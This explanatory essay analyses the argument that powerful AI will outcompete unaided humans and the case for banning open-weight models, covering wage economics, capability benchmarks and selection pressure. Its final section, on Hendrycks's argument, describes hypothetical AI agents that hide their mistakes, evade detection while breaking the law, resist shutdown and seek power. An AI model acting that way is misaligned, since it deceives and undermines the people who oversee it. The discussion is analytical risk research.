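# Will powerful AI outcompete unmodified humans, and should that halt open-source AI?

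## The argument and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming or diagnosing an illness. Several large companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If they succeed, people will share the economy with machines that do most jobs better than they can and that can be copied as fast as people supply computers to run them. Some writers expect these machines to outcompete people, and some of them add that governments must stop developers from publishing powerful models for anyone to download.

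Governments are already considering how much to restrict open AI models. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that by August 2026 Chinese developers had published models that came close to the strongest American ones, and US officials were weighing closer scrutiny of them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies warned against "premature restrictions" in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and pointed to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. That software was never seriously close to a general ban, but *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) notes that existing proposals for AI would in practice rule out the open release of some of the most capable models.

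The argument for such a ban has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will exceed unaided humans at nearly all tasks.
2. Competition will then move work, resources and decisions from people to AI.
3. Open release of powerful models makes this shift faster, or makes it impossible to reverse.
4. A halt on open development, meaning a legal ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, would prevent the shift at an acceptable cost.

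Conclusion: governments should halt open development.

### The worry before modern AI

The first two premises are much older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, who later became known as a novelist. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to people as plants and animals are shaped by natural selection. He wrote that people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

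Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He saw that this protection depended on machines being unable to reproduce without help, and noted that people had every interest in changing that. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, though this is hard to take quite at face value. If that was impossible, he argued, people's servitude to machines had already begun. According to the editorial note in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, the letter is connected with the origins of his novel *Erewhon*.

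The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out a more careful version in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which imagines that people could copy their minds into computers. The copies would find it cheaper to hire a specialised module for arithmetic than to keep the skill themselves, and would later do the same with language and even with decisions about their own lives. Copies that insisted on doing everything themselves would be like people who knit their own cardigans, and would lose ground to the rest. The process could end in a rich, technologically powerful society with no conscious beings. It is driven by selection pressure, the tendency of competition to spread whatever traits help their bearers grow, whether or not anyone wants them.

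Bostrom thought there was no strong reason either to assume this would happen or to rule it out. He also thought the long record of progress offers little reassurance, because only a lineage that happened to do well could have produced anyone to look back on it.

Bostrom wrote that laws against building dangerous systems might help in particular cases but could not be enough. A country that protected its people at the expense of productivity would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would resume between countries. He concluded that if the bad course is the default, only a "singleton" could prevent it, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. That power could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code with its own means of enforcement. Anyone who uses his reasoning to support a halt therefore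 has to explain who would enforce it across borders and what would keep the enforcer in check.

### Three senses of "outcompete"

Bostrom noticed that one life form can outcompete another in two ways. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. In the debate about AI, "outcompete" can also mean that humans lose wages.

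In the wage sense, AI outcompetes people for paid work. Suppose a translator charges 200 dollars for a contract and a model does equally good work for 2 dollars. She can keep her customers only by charging about 2 dollars, and nobody can live on that. Bostrom discusses this case in "Of horses and men", part of chapter 11 of his later book *Superintelligence*. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group post, he assumed that cheap substitutes for human labour arrive rapidly, that regulation is light and that the law strongly protects property. Wages then settle near the price of the substitutes.

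If humans are outcompeted in the sense of losing influence, they keep their lives and perhaps their comforts, but their choices stop making a difference. A company's board might let an AI system decide on investments because companies whose boards decide for themselves earn less. The directors still meet and sign the papers, but their signatures don't change the result. When this happens across a whole society, it is called gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover.

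People could grow richer and still lose influence. In an example with invented figures, people start with 99 per cent of all wealth and their holdings grow by 2 per cent a year, while the 1 per cent under AI control grows by 20 per cent a year. After thirty years people are about 80 per cent richer, but their share of all wealth has fallen to 43 per cent. After forty years it is 13 per cent.

In the gravest sense, being outcompeted means not surviving. If AI systems that need land, water and electricity can outbid or overpower the people who use those resources to grow food, the people starve. Bostrom doubted that a weaker group could stop far more productive competitors from seizing its property in the long run, so he did not regard a shrinking share as stable.

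People can suffer one of these losses without the others. A landlord or a pensioner already lives without a wage, and the domesticated humans Butler imagined have no influence but live rather well. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a government could in principle make up for lost wages by taxing the machines and paying people, but nothing could make up for extinction. Anyone who uses evidence about jobs to warn about human survival has to explain how one loss would lead to the other.

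### Why "unmodified" matters

An unmodified or unaided human has an ordinary biological brain and body, with no implant, no genetic enhancement and no AI acting for them. Premise 1 is only about such people. It could be true of a lawyer who works alone but false of one who directs twenty AI agents, or of a future lawyer with a computer link in her brain.

Limiting the premise to unmodified, or unaided, humans makes it easier to accept but weakens what follows from it. Many office workers already use AI every day, so strictly speaking they are no longer unaided. If aided people can keep pace with AI, the defeat of unaided people might only mean that people change how they work, as they did when they adopted engines and calculators. The argument reaches its conclusion only if aided people lose too, or if something is wrong with a world in which people must accept an implant or an AI agent to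 matter.

### Open, closed and government-only AI

The behaviour of a modern AI model depends on its weights, billions or trillions of numbers set during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in its customer service. Airbnb says it runs such models only through approved providers in the United States, which is possible because the weights are public.

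Open-source AI in the strict sense requires the developer to publish the training code and information about the training data as well as the model's weights, so that outsiders can examine how the model was made and rebuild it. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, calls releasing only the weights merely "open distribution". His institute's standard requires the code, the tooling, and either the training data or a documented account of it that others can audit. In public debate, "open source" often means open weights alone. Nobel and colleagues object to this usage in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan because an AI system has many components, from computing hardware to the instructions that steer a finished model, and a developer can open or close each one separately.

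A halt that banned only the publishing of weights would still let a developer publish its methods and data, from which a rival with enough hardware could train a similar model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed this wider kind of openness in an early email that Willison (2024) quotes. He wrote that if AI capabilities rose very abruptly (a "hard takeoff") and safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He therefore thought it acceptable not to share the science as AGI came nearer.

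A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and others can use it only through a service. The developer can monitor how customers use it, refuse some of them or switch it off. A government with power over the developer can make it do the same. In 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline under an export-control order, according to Stanford HAI. No such order can reach every copy of a model once people have downloaded its weights. Supporters of a halt see this as the chief danger of openness. Landay instead concludes from the Anthropic case that access to closed models can become a bargaining chip, with the people who rely on them caught in the middle.

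Under government-only AI, only a state, or a project it controls, may build or run the most powerful models. A halt on open development is much less restrictive, since any number of companies could still sell access to closed models. Both raise the fear of concentration of power, in which control over AI, and through it over people, passes to a few who cannot be removed or checked.

Many rules now under discussion are much narrower than a halt to open-source AI. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives urged a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and the removal of such models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These measures would limit who may use certain models and where, but would not stop anyone from publishing weights.

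### What the conclusion depends on

The conclusion needs all four premises. Even if AI stays behind people across a broad range of work, open models could help criminals or hostile states, but that is an argument about misuse and needs different evidence. Superior ability does not displace people by itself, so premise 2 needs its own support. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for many years, but people still follow human tournaments. Laws can also reserve offices, such as judgeships, for humans.

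Premise 3 is about the difference open release makes compared with a world that has only closed models. If closed models alone would take over the work and the decisions, banning open ones would leave people no better off. The premise also combines two claims, that openness makes the shift faster and that it makes the shift irreversible. The second is more serious, because a somewhat faster shift may give society some months less to prepare, while an irreversible one removes the chance to correct a mistake.

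Premise 4 also contains two claims, that a halt would work and that the harm it caused would be acceptable. A halt that only delayed the shift would not satisfy the premise as worded, although the delay could still be worthwhile. If a narrower rule had the same effect and did less harm, there would be no case for a full halt. According to Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, some of that harm would fall on American start-ups, because many of them build on open models and cannot afford what Anthropic and OpenAI charge.

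The argument also assumes that it would be bad for people to lose, though this judgement is seldom listed with the four premises. Bostrom defended it against the idea that the fitter party deserves to win. If a plague killed every mammal, he argued, the germ would have proved fitter, but its victory would still not be good. Few people would dispute the judgement where survival is at stake, but it is less obvious for wages, since many people would gladly give up their jobs if they kept the income.

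People who accept the forecast draw opposing conclusions from it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the wide release of AGI would make it virtually inevitable that machines replace humans as Earth's dominant beings. He wants to halt all AGI development, not just open release, until people can definitely keep it under control.

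In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, accepted that no combination of humans "using tools with their hands" could compete with a superintelligent AI. But he thought only a powerful world government could stop every small group from building one, and he feared that restriction might entrench the power of a few people. He therefore favoured open work on connecting human minds more closely to computers.

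Buterin accepts premises 1 and 2 and rejects premise 4, which is consistent. Others who reject premise 4 are less alarmed. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, predicts that open weights will probably be unsustainable in the long run but does not favor spending political capital on banning them now. It estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, and argues that if developers had their closed models under control by the time open models became dangerous, that lead would allow for a warning and some preparation.

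## How AI could push human wages below a living

People have handed work to machines for more than two centuries, and average wages have risen. The median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, according to the economist Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, reposted 2026). Workers who lost one kind of job found another, often in a new occupation. Smith's examples include the dance therapist, a job that did not exist in 1950.

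Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AGI may break this pattern and push wages below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the rest to people. Barnett defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical work and any new jobs that growth creates, so displaced workers could not escape by changing occupations.

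### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

The standard reply to this worry is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another producer would. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 reports or 10 designs in an hour, while a person can produce one report or a hundredth of a design. The AI is better at both, but its owner gives up a tenth of a design for each report, while the person gives up only a hundredth. Both gain if she writes reports and trades them for designs at any price between a hundredth and a tenth of a design per report.

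The same reasoning works however good the AI becomes, so she will always have something to sell, but the price can be tiny. If a design sells for 5 dollars, she can get at most 50 cents for a report that takes her an hour. That is ten times what she would earn by making designs herself, but too little to live on.

Barnett argues that anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage, but that wage may not buy enough food, even though comparative advantage shows that people gain from trade. According to *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, the principle also doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who receives the gains.

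### The ceiling on a wage

Like the translator's customers, an employer will not pay a person more than the same work would cost from an AI. Let c be the cost of running the AI for an hour, and let q be the number of human hours it takes to do what the AI does in that hour. The employer who uses the AI pays c for q hours' worth of human work, or c/q for each hour. The human wage w for that task therefore has a ceiling:

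w ≤ c/q

If an hour of AI costs 2 dollars and replaces four hours of human work, the ceiling on the human wage is 2 dollars divided by 4, or 50 cents an hour. At that wage, someone who works 2,000 hours a year earns 1,000 dollars. If compute, the computing power AI runs on, is so scarce that an hour of equally capable AI costs 200 dollars, the ceiling rises to 50 dollars an hour, or 100,000 dollars a year.

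Which case holds depends on the price of compute. If chipmakers and data centres can expand as fast as demand, competition between sellers pushes c down towards the cost of building and powering the machines. If they can't, buyers bid c up to what an hour of AI would earn in its best alternative use. Better AI also lowers the ceiling, unless c rises as fast as q. At 200 dollars an hour, an AI that replaces 400 human hours brings the ceiling back to 50 cents.

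The ceiling on wages applies only where buyers accept the AI's work as equal to a person's. Wages can fall below the ceiling if many displaced workers apply for the same jobs.

### How wages could fall before AI can do everything

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises exponentially as computing improves. The tasks complement each other, so the economy needs all of them, as a restaurant needs both cooking and washing-up.

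Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and L the amount of labour. K and L are measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Firms spread their capital over the automated tasks, so each of those tasks gets K/Φ. Workers do the remaining tasks, so each of those gets L/(1−Φ). Labour is scarcer than capital, and earns more per unit, as long as K/Φ is larger than L/(1−Φ), that is, as long as Φ is smaller than K/(K+L).

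As automation advances, capital spreads across more tasks and workers crowd into fewer. Labour loses its premium when Φ, the share of tasks machines can do, reaches K/(K+L), where K is capital and L is labour. If capital and labour are equal, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at ten elevenths, or about 91 per cent. Korinek and Suh calculate how wages would change in the second case, assuming that tasks depend strongly on each other. Total wages grow until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, start to fall soon afterwards, and lose about 85 per cent of their value before the threshold.

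The outcome depends on how fast automation advances compared with investment, because additional capital makes the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption about automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks always remain too complex for machines, and the share left to people shrinks by 1 per cent a year | They rise indefinitely, and output grows about 2 per cent a year |
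| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but an endless series of harder ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

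Korinek and Suh took the 20-year and five-year periods from an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, rather than deriving them from data. A "collapse" here means that a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. They set no subsistence level, so we cannot tell from their results whether anyone could live on the remaining wage.

### Where wages would settle

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that after AGI arrives, a finite amount of compute can reproduce any human work and the supply of compute grows without limit. Employers then value an hour of work by the compute it saves. If it takes α units of compute to reproduce the hour and each unit is worth A, the wage settles at A × α. This equals the ceiling c/q, because an AI that uses m units of compute an hour costs c = A × m and replaces q = m/α human hours.

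Restrepo finds that A settles at a constant value, so wages stop growing while output keeps growing with the supply of compute. Labour's share of income falls towards zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54. At 10^18 operations a second each, ten billion people would supply about one part in 10^26 of the total.

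He also explains why comparative advantage does not reserve any essential work for people. If AI did some essential tasks and people did the others, AI's output would grow with compute while people's output stayed the same, and the shortage of human output would soon hold back the whole economy. It would then be profitable to use AI for the human tasks too. Only work the economy can do without, such as crafts or live performance, might be left to people alone. Even there, Restrepo expects wages below A × α, since employers would automate the work if wages were higher.

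Yet he concludes that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. To prove this, he imagines moving some workers to a zone without AI, where they produce as people did before. If wages outside the zone had fallen below the old level, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources as efficiently as it can. The proof covers only the sum of wages, so particular workers can still lose. When AI becomes able to do the last of a worker's tasks, her wage drops at once if compute is already plentiful and changes gradually if compute is scarce.

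The proof works only if compute and human skill are the sole scarce inputs. The workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and the AI economy would compete with them for both. Barnett bases his forecast on this kind of competition. In his formula, output depends on technology, labour, capital and land, and employers pay workers what one more hour of labour adds to output. Suppose AGI multiplies the labour supply by s and investment multiplies capital by s, while land stays the same. If landowners receive a share d of all income, wages are multiplied by s^(−d).

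In one example, Korinek and Suh give a fixed resource a share, d, of 10 per cent. At that share, hundredfold growth in labour and capital cuts wages by 37 per cent, which modest technical progress could offset. Without technical progress, labour and capital would have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut wages to a tenth of their original level. Korinek and Suh find that wages fall faster than this because scarce resources also discourage investment. In their business-as-usual scenario with a fixed resource, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its premium after about 25.

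Barnett also describes a faster way for wages to fall. Companies can add AI workers as quickly as they can obtain hardware, but railways and factories take much longer to build. If labour grows tenfold, capital stays the same and workers receive 60 per cent of income, wages fall by 60 per cent under the formula. Barnett thinks AI-driven innovation may outweigh this effect for many years, but it cannot do so for ever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply output by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which he considers physically impossible. Once innovation slows, scarce land and energy push wages down.

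In an economy without AI, starvation sets a floor under wages. If wages stay below subsistence, workers die, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. AGI would remove this floor, because AI workers could keep working as long as they had enough energy, which may cost less than a person's food. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are his guesses, and they already allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer people.

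Korinek and Suh also show that AI could raise wages by automating research. In that version of their model, technology improves so quickly that wages recover after a collapse and then grow ever faster. This version leaves out scarce resources, which they think will probably limit both production and research eventually.

### Income without wages

A person who loses her wage may still have other income. Korinek and Suh treat the whole population as one household that owns all the capital. In their baseline AGI scenario, this household grows richer after wages collapse, as output rises by 18 per cent a year. Real households own very different amounts of capital. To live on 30,000 dollars a year without a wage, someone who earns 5 per cent on her savings needs 600,000 dollars.

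Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict in *Life after work* that wages will collapse but most people will be far better off, because people also receive income from investments. Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, published the essay on its blog, and the three authors have a stake in an optimistic answer. Barnett had earlier named government welfare and charity as further sources of income, and warned that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

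Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, expects most income to go to the owners of compute. He proposes a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing the returns. He also finds that the total of wages and land rents would still rise if land were scarce. A landowner could therefore gain while her tenant lost, even if neither owned any compute.

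Below-subsistence wages would therefore kill people only if they had no other adequate income. But wages also give people leverage. Restrepo argues that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, while after AGI nobody would miss their work. People who live on transfers cannot threaten to strike, which is one way lost wages could lead to gradual disempowerment.

### Reasons wages might hold

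The best-known optimistic case is Smith's, and it depends on scarce compute. In his example, a unit of compute produces 1,000 dollars of value in an hour as a doctor and 2,000 dollars as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces 200 dollars. A hospital must outbid the engineering firm for the compute, so c is 2,000 dollars. The AI does the work of five human doctors, so the ceiling on a human doctor's hourly wage is 2,000/5, or 400 dollars. That is more than the 200 dollars her hour is worth, so the hospital can afford to keep her.

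The doctor keeps her job only while valuable engineering work remains undone. If compute became so plentiful that the best use for another unit was worth only 20 dollars, c would fall to 20 dollars and her wage ceiling to 4 dollars. Smith replies that a richer society always finds more to spend money on, so the value of AI's best uses rises without limit as AI spreads. Restrepo finds instead that the value of a unit of compute falls as the supply grows, then levels off above zero. Neither argument establishes whether the wage at that level would be 50 cents or 50 dollars.

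Computing power could well be scarce at first. Restrepo cites an estimate that all the computers in the economy can perform about 10^21 operations a second, which would match the computing power of between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain does, it could replace very few people. But chipmakers have added capacity since that estimate, and nobody knows how much computing power AI will eventually need to do an hour of human work.

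Smith acknowledges that his argument would have failed for horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Their numbers still collapsed after motor vehicles arrived, because the land and care they needed had become more valuable elsewhere. People don't need compute, but they need energy and land, which AI also uses. If energy were the only limit on compute, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food.

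Smith doubts this will happen for two reasons. The cost of chip factories doubles roughly every four years, which makes it hard to turn more energy into more compute. He also expects governments to step in before people starve, and in the 2026 version he calls for laws that limit how much land and energy data centres may use. His optimism therefore depends partly on political action, which people without capital would also depend on. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, replies that comparative advantage rests on simplifying assumptions that fail when conditions differ too much from those it was built for.

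Some customers may want a human to do the work. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps for people even though machines could do it, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible. But there may not be enough, and pay would fall if all displaced workers competed for them.

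These jobs may not last either. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving decisions to people, and a robot priest might one day pass for a human. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI as skilled as the world's best experts were available at any hour. He assumes that enough compute can always make up for the missing human touch. If some people would refuse the AI at any price, the ceiling does not apply to work done for them, and what they pay depends on how rich they are. Smith imagines haircuts at 300 dollars and doctor's visits at 2,000.

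Bottlenecks, the necessary tasks that AI can't yet do, could protect wages for as long as they last. If AI takes over four fifths of the work on a new medicine but people must still run the clinical trials that make up the other fifth, output per worker can rise at most fivefold. Any company that wants more medicines then has to hire more trial staff, whose pay rises because AI has made the rest of the work cheap. Restrepo accepts that such workers would earn a large premium for a while, but expects AGI to take over their tasks eventually.

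This is why the word "nearly" matters in premise 1, that AI will exceed unaided humans at nearly all tasks. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if a large enough set of essential tasks always remains with people, but collapse if that set shrinks too quickly, even while some human tasks remain. Governments could slow automation to protect wages. In their simulation, this works and society gives up little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

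### What tests of AI ability show

The most widely used measure of how AI compares with unaided people comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long people take to complete a large set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later lowered its recent figures by up to 20 per cent.

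By 2026, METR's test could no longer reliably measure frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few tasks that long. The chart therefore can't show whether a model at that ceiling is slightly or much better than the previous one.

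METR responded in November with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' ability to help with AI research is also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

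Developers can train a model by trial and error on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. This is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in the choice of a research direction. The cost of checking also affects wages. Suppose the 2-dollar AI that replaces four human hours fails half the time. If a computer can spot the failures, the employer pays 4 dollars for an average of two attempts, and the ceiling on the human wage is 1 dollar an hour. If a person must spend an hour on each check at 40 dollars, two attempts cost 84 dollars and the ceiling is 21 dollars an hour. An AI's poor judgement and the difficulty of checking its work can therefore keep human wages up even where the AI is fast and cheap.

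Statisticians have also questioned what the horizon measures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, but beyond that, longer tasks were harder. The step from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. A straight line on METR's chart may hide that progress gets harder as tasks get longer.

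The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

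### Work outside the tests

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that employers care less about AI's test scores than about whether it can do the job. Lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, so passing the bar exam does not prove that a model can replace them. This is a good reason not to infer premise 1 from exam results. It is less convincing against METR's tasks, which resemble real software work more closely, and Kaplan does not explain why AI could not learn the rest of a lawyer's job.

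Data from inside AI companies support a milder version of his doubt. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. It finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam uses almost no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail.

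Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's examination of Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speedup to AI use, but stressed that this share was uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely contributed on its own. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

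Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Even if the findings are accurate, they describe researchers working with AI, while premise 1 compares AI with people who work without it. The findings show that AI was already speeding up some of the most skilled work in the economy but had not yet replaced the people who do it.

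These measurements support premise 1 for software tasks that a computer can check. They do not yet support it for nearly all tasks, because they largely leave out physical work, and models still fall short where success depends on judgement. The rapid improvement is a reason to expect AI to spread to more kinds of work, but it does not show when that will happen or what an hour of the AI would cost.

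Wages are a poor early warning of a later collapse in pay. In Korinek and Suh's calculation with abundant capital, total wages were still growing when machines could do four fifths of all tasks, so a healthy labour market would fit both their AGI scenarios and business as usual. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, total output in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, and wages in occupations that rely on thinking are 11.5 per cent lower. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they would without AI. These projections come from a company that sells AI, and they describe a painful shift between occupations, with wages still far above the level at which nobody could live on them.

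## How competition could favour AI over people

Premise 2 is that competition will move resources and decisions, as well as work, from people to AI. This can happen even while wages rise, as long as organisations that rely on AI grow faster than those that rely on people.

Suppose firms run by AI hold 1 per cent of a market and firms run by people hold the other 99 per cent. The AI-run firms' yearly growth rate is higher by g, and both rates compound continuously. After t years, the sales of AI-run firms divided by the sales of human-run firms equal

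(1/99) × e^(g × t)

If AI-run firms start with 1% of the market and their continuous growth rate exceeds that of other firms by a constant g a year, they reach half the market in ln(99)/g years, where ln(99) is about 4.6. That takes about 23 years if the gap is 20 percentage points, and about 92 years if it is 5 points.

The change is easy to overlook at first. With the 20-point gap, AI-run firms hold only 10 per cent of the market after 12 years, but 90 per cent after 34. As with people's wealth in the earlier example, human-run firms can keep growing while their share shrinks.

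The gap matters much more than the starting point. Starting at 2 per cent instead of 1 speeds up the shift to AI-run firms by three and a half years, while halving the gap to 10 points delays it by 23 years. A tax or rule that narrows the gap can therefore delay the shift by decades, but the shift continues until the gap closes. The gap would also change without intervention. Human-run firms may copy their rivals, which would speed up the shift, and customers may prefer human-run firms, which would slow or reverse it.

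### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Firms that use AI also choose between many AI systems, and their choices could affect what AI becomes. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, expects the result to be bad for people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that the most influential AI systems will then probably be selfish.

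The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Early browsers had different features, developers built each version on the last, and users abandoned the ones that worked badly. Microsoft eventually gave up Internet Explorer and moved to a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

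Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all three conditions. He expects many AI systems rather than a single dominant one, because armies, companies and private users will adapt models to their different needs. Later systems resemble earlier ones when developers copy a model, adjust it, or reuse its design and training data. Some systems spread faster than others because they are more accurate or efficient.

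Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next, but he does not work through a case. The equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's level of the trait, w is the number of copies that individual leaves, and Δz is the change in the trait between the individual and its copies. E and a bar both mark averages. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

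Suppose 10 out of 100 AI agents hide their mistakes. They look more reliable, so customers replace each of them with three copies and each honest agent with two. The next generation has 30 agents that hide mistakes and 180 that don't, so the share that hide mistakes rises from 10 to 14.3 per cent. The Price equation gives the same increase, because the covariance between hiding mistakes and number of copies (0.09) divided by the average number of copies (2.1) is 0.043. If nothing else changes, about 86 per cent of agents hide their mistakes after ten generations. Hendrycks stresses that a generation of AI could one day last minutes, while a human generation lasts decades.

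### Why he expects selfish AI

Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps an individual's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by another male, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for sparing such cubs would soon die out.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour similar behaviour in AI. If one company instructs its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents will earn more whenever breaking the law is profitable and goes undetected. Agents that only seem useful may also spread, as may agents that are hard to switch off because a business depends on them. Managers would give up control in small steps. A company whose AI has made good advertisements for a year might stop giving it detailed instructions,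 then give it a bank account, and later let it hire and fire staff.

This definition of selfishness is broad. Hendrycks often counts an AI as selfish when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless, a standard that a power loom would also meet. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, also counts AI systems as selfish when they help people build AI that is more intelligent and harder to understand. Successful AI systems will almost certainly be selfish in this sense. But the catastrophe Hendrycks fears comes from AI that deceives people, resists shutdown and seeks power, and replacing workers is not evidence that an AI will do those things.

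He also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself and could learn other games, but its decisions were harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. Developers gave up some understanding of their systems for better performance, but this does not show that the newer systems are more selfish.

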